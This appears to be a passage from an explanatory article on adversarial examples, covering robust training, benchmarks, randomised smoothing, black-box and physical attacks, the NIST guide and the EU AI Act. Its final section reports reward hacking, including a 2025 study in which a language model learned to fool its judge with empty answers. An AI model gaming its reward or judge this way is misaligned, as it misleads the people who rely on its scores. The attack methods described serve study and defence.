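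If the true inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it. But PGD can miss the maximum, and a network can be robust on its training images without being robust on new ones. Adversarial training therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust, so its robustness has to be tested. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about 46% accurate under PGD and 64% accurate against adversarial examples made for other networks.

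Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a step of adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks must be considerably larger than networks that only need to classify unaltered images, because the boundaries between classes are more complicated. The protection also depends on the distance measure used in training, since training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited robustness to other kinds.

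Robust networks also usually have lower *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images that they classify correctly. TRADES, a training loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds an adversarial term to the ordinary loss. The term's weight, β, sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 for their networks.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

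AutoAttack combines four attacks to reduce the risk that a designer tests a defence with a weak one. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

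A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness in a new design. The leaderboard *RobustBench*, which ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, therefore restricts the kinds of model that can enter. Its organisers also invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that the model's robustness was overestimated.

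*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. The last column shows how much clean accuracy all the robust models in the category lose on average, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
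|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an ordinary network of the same design for every robust model. Many CIFAR models could be compared only with a network of a related design. When only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points. A robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, by 0.4 points each time.

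All four records belong to one 2024 project, MeanSparse, and the leaderboard has no model from a later year. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a randomised network without adversarial training. The attack was a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The previous best for a randomised defence under that protocol was 71.29%. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the table's 75.28%, because the tests differ. Randomness is also one of the three sources of obfuscated gradients, so an attack designed for this network would be a more convincing test than a standard one.

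### How far more computing power can go

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, partly through larger models and millions of synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this could continue. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

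L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other constants come from the fit (this β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E stays. When converted to accuracy, this remaining loss corresponds to a plateau near 90%.

The formula also showed that earlier networks were too large for their training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to choose better sizes and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% at L∞ ε = 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record. Training that network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measured range and assumes today's training methods, so it shows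 that scale alone is impractical but doesn't rule out reaching 90%.

To find out why the plateau is below 100%, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the picture look like an object of a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

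The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but the study was small and its participants knew the project. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so not all of the 10% error comes from the perturbations. Still, the invalid images make up 7% of the test set, and misclassifying them shouldn't count against a network. Excluding them raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so most of the gap between the network and people remains.

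### Breaking defences automatically

Researchers have broken more than thirty published defences, usually by studying each one and designing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The score depends only on how many of these images the defended network gets wrong, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack.

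To find realistic targets, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after hours of work, but they got 51 implementations from 46 papers working. They added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, at 75% and 79%, but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 30%. Models with similar results on clean exercises can therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack ordinary research code.

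An agent's success doesn't always refute the original defence, because some of the implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. But the agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents based on Claude that devised white-box attacks on language models, mainly by recombining known ideas. These attacks outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. If such agents become cheap and reliable, designers could use them to test every new defence with attacks adapted to it, which AutoAttack does not do.

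### Randomised smoothing

A proof can rule out every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The most widely used method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019. Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label.

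The noisy copies of x and of a perturbed image x + δ form two clouds of points. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily. So if f labels 90% of the first cloud "cat", it must also label much of the second cloud "cat", whatever kind of network f is.

Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common label, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the probability for the runner-up, B. The worst case for A is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side. Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. If the attacker moves the image a distance r towards it, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the worst case for B, its probability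 rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The label can't change until the two are equal, which happens when

Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

and therefore

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This r is the *certified radius*, measured in the L2 norm. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so r is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about three brightness steps out of 255 to every value. The usual test allows up to eight steps per value, which corresponds to an L2 length of up to 1.74.

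Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates it from samples and puts a cautious lower bound in the formula. This usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network for each image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). The chance that the certificate is wrong is typically set at 0.1%.

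An ordinary network classifies images with this much noise poorly. It needs training on noisy images or a second network that removes the noise first. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested the second approach in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove the noise. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with at least the stated certified radius. In the last row, another smoothed network sets σ for each image, and the classifier was trained further to match.

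| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The zeros in the table come from the limited number of samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Choosing σ for each image gave some protection at every radius in the table, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better up to a radius of 1.25.

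Certified accuracy is far below the accuracy measured in attack tests. At an L2 radius of 1.75, enough to cover the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, no method in the table certifies more than 9% of images. The best adversarially trained network classifies 75% correctly under AutoAttack at the same L∞ limit. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because an L2 ball that contains all the allowed L∞ changes also contains many others.

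On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, with σ = 0.5. These figures are higher than those for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet pictures have many more pixels, so a radius of 1.0 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by less than one brightness step.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with standard smoothing took 14 seconds on a fast graphics card. Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs of the network with calculations based on a linear approximation of it, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They describe the guarantee as formal, but their sampling gives a bound only for the approximation, so the certified radius could be too large if the real network behaves differently under noise.

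### Exact bounds and the value of a certificate

Bound propagation gives certificates with no chance of sampling error. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, such as its original value plus or minus ε, and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible logit is above every other label's highest possible logit, no adversarial example exists within those pixel ranges.

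The computed ranges are often too wide, because simple interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. For instance, if a lies between 0 and 1, a − a is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Over many layers, such errors can make a robust network impossible to certify. Exact verifiers such as α,β-CROWN tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases by whether individual ReLU units are on or off. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, so these methods suit small networks. Smoothing remains the usual choice for large ones.

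A valid certificate may offer less security than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it guarantees only that the label stays the same under small changes to the input, not that the label is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for every image. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, so a system can't use the certificate to tell whether someone has altered an image. Attackers who can see certificates can use them to guide the search for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

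The objection about certified adversarial examples is weaker when the attacker stays within the certified radius. If an altered image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the original is less than 0.64 away, the classifier must give both the same label, so the alteration can't have caused the error. A certified adversarial example must therefore lie farther from its original than its own certified radius. This is easy to arrange on CIFAR-10, where most certified radii are smaller than perturbations that people would hardly notice. An attacker can also rotate or shift the picture, which may be a large change in the L2 norm but hardly matters to a person. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who keeps to the certified limit, but a real attacker has no reason to do so.

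## Real-world attacks, legal rules and the link to AI alignment

In the usual laboratory test, the attacker has the network's weights and exact control of every pixel, but the size of the change is limited to ε. Outside the laboratory, attackers often lack the weights or can't edit the pixels directly, which makes their work harder, although being free to make changes larger than ε helps them.

### Attacks without the weights

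A black-box attacker can send inputs to a model but can't see inside it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, describe two ways to attack a model under these limits.

One way to attack a model without access to its internals is to build a substitute. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records its outputs, and trains their own network to reproduce them. They then run an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submit the results to the target, relying on transferability. Some attackers skip the queries and attack several of their own networks at once, since an example that fools all of them has a good chance of fooling another.

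The other is to let the target's answers guide the search. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by measuring it. They raise pixel value i by a small amount h, then lower it by h, and compare the scores f:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of 1 to value i alone. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, this would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods estimate it from far fewer measurements or use other kinds of search. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small random steps, undoing any step that restores the correct label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Limits on queries therefore raise the cost of an attack, but they have to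 be quite strict to prevent one.

Some attackers don't need to know which image the model will receive. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found small perturbations that each change a network's label for most images and also work on networks of other designs.

### Altered objects

An attacker who can't edit a camera's image can instead alter the object in front of it. But the object's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. A method called *expectation over transformation* simulates many viewing conditions and chooses the alteration that works best on average. It uses the same averaging of gradients that defeats randomised defences.

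The best-known example is from 2017–2018, when Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. But the classifier was a research model that only had to identify a sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in a scene. Systems that do both are harder to fool, because they process many overlapping regions at different scales. The stickers also give an attacker little advantage over cruder methods. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could knock it down.

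A more recent line of attack concerns depth. Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is then

Z = F·B / s

where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and s is the shift in pixels. Suppose F is 1,000 and B is 0.3 metres. A point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If it lies on a pattern of stripes that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, and those correspond to 15 and 7.5 metres.

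The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, causing an autonomous vehicle's perception system to place part of the car closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Ordinary striped objects such as fences can also cause the error, so it is a safety problem even without an attacker.

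The tests took place in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. They show that the weakness can affect a complete perception system, but not how often an attack would work in traffic, and the university's announcement gives no success rates or distances. Stripes alone may not be enough. The University of Florida team found that a small pattern can work if it is well placed, but *DepthVanish* (2025) reports a test in which simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect. The estimated distance was 7.1 metres, and the true distance was 7 metres.

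The opposite error, missing an obstacle, may be more dangerous. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a computed texture that covers an object and makes its estimated depth blend into the background. In a full driving system, the texture caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning. The tests used simulations and real stereo images.

Rampazzi's team also developed defences that address the ambiguity. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more examples.

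### Documented harm

People have used evasion to commit fraud, but the documented cases involve simple disguises. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. In a 2022 case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

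Vassilev and colleagues also report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. In demonstrations, researchers have evaded several commercial malware and email filters with more technical methods.

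The guide's real-world cases include no crash or injury caused by an altered sign or pattern. One may have happened anyway, since a crash investigation could easily miss such a cause. The known harm comes from attackers who didn't need gradients.

### The NIST guide and the EU AI Act

The current edition of the NIST guide, from March 2025, defines evasion as an attempt to generate adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs whose classification the attacker can change to any class they choose, "often with only minimal perturbation". Because of the word "often", the definition covers visible changes such as wigs and blurred logos as well as changes that nobody can see.

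The guide sorts attacks on predictive AI by whether the attacker wants to disrupt other people's access to the system (*availability breakdown*), make it produce the outputs the attacker wants (*integrity violation*), or extract restricted information (*privacy compromise*). Evasion is an integrity violation. The guide also sorts attackers by knowledge, adding a gray-box category between white-box and black-box for attackers who may know the network's design but not its weights. The guide is voluntary and sets no required level of robustness.

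The EU AI Act, which will be binding, requires high-risk AI systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 15(5), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

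The article doesn't specify an ε, a test or a minimum robust accuracy. It requires only that the solutions suit the circumstances and the risks. This is sensible for a law about a changing technology, but a company can't tell whether a robust accuracy of 60% would be enough. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the legal terms with machine-learning research to help those who will write the standards.

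Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The general starting date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the standards were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

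The amendments leave the wording of Article 15 unchanged but add another way to satisfy its cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions.

Article 15 also won't cover some of the best-known cases. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles, and Article 15 isn't one of them. VDA, the German car-industry association, supported this separate treatment while legislators were negotiating the Act, and noted that the requirements would have to be added to vehicle law instead. Annex III also excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and this exclusion seems to apply to checks like ID.me's.

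### The argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Article 15(5) is about outsiders who attack a system. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a related danger that needs no outsider. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. If the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to score outputs, then training may exploit that network's errors. The argument has three premises:

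1. Some goals involve concepts too abstract for a formula, so a learned model has to score them.
2. Learned models give some inputs scores that are badly wrong.
3. A system trained to raise its score searches, in effect, for those inputs.

If all three hold, the system can produce outputs that score well but that nobody wanted. Amodei and colleagues call this *reward hacking*. They say cautiously that abstract concepts will "possibly" need learned models and that such models "can be" vulnerable.

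A short program can determine who won a game of Go or whether computer code passes a set of tests, so these goals don't need a learned model. No such program can determine whether an answer is helpful or honest, so developers collect people's judgements and train a reward model to predict them. Using exact rules instead of a learned model removes the part of the problem that involves adversarial examples, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues cite an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit to keep time, but produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

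### Go programs

Image classifiers score some inputs wrongly, but a more capable model might not. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human, is a good test of this. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. When looking ahead, the attacking program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attack needed the network's outputs but not gradients through its weights.

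A program built to attack the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

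In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training a new attacker after the defence was complete:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| KataGo and an attacker trained against each other over several rounds | 81% |
| A new Go program used a different network design, a vision transformer | 78% |

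Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The failure is striking because Go has fixed rules and a small board, and the defenders knew what kind of mistake to look for.

The experiments are strong evidence that high average skill doesn't remove exploitable errors. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the attacker could train for a long time against an opponent that no longer changed, whereas a developer can update a reward model while another system trains against it. Language models also remain vulnerable to crafted inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the models researchers use to judge other models' outputs can be vulnerable too.

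### Optimisation against reward models

The premise that training searches for errors is the easiest to doubt. An image attacker follows the gradient of the scoring network directly to the pixels, whereas reinforcement learning usually sees only the scores of outputs that the system happens to produce. If it never produces a badly misjudged output, training can't reinforce one. Developers also commonly keep the system close to its starting point by maximising

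average reward − λ · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one, and λ sets the strength of the restraint.

The lack of gradients is only a partial protection. Black-box attackers can succeed using only scores, and a training run may score a very large number of outputs. Unlike an adversarial image, an output also doesn't have to look ordinary, though this makes some reward hacking easy for a person to notice.

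Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of the restraint in 2022. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised a language model's outputs against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small model picks its favourite. This gives KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000. With d = √KL, the improvement in the gold score closely followed

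R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls, even though the small model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data helped. Adding the KL penalty didn't give a better gold score at a given distance from the original model, so it worked much like stopping early.

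This supports the argument only in part, because moderate optimisation against an imperfect reward model was useful and only continuing too long did harm. The gold score also comes from another model, so the experiment measures a growing disagreement between models, and people might have judged the outputs differently.

In a 2025 study by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, a language model learned to fool its judge during training, although nobody had designed an attack. The researchers were training the model to solve problems, and the judge, a second language model, rewarded each answer that it considered equivalent to a reference answer. In one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and merely announced a solution, but the judge accepted them.

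The researchers then gave ten such empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of problems. One judge, built specifically to check answers, accepted a single blank space as correct for 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics set. Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge with 20,000 additional examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, and it made almost no errors on the ten answers. The failed training run had moved far from the original model, so it doesn't show that a run kept close to the original would also have failed. The Go results are a reason to test the new judge on more than the ten known answers, by training another system against it.

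Amodei and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2016, with a reward function that is itself an agent and looks for situations the trained system rates highly but a person rates poorly. They add that this agent would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the system it checks. They also suggest combining several reward models, which helps less if the models share the same errors, as networks trained on similar data often do. Even a reward model with no adversarial examples would not prevent other kinds of reward hacking. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can get a full score by closing its eyes, even though the reward model scores the dark image correctly.
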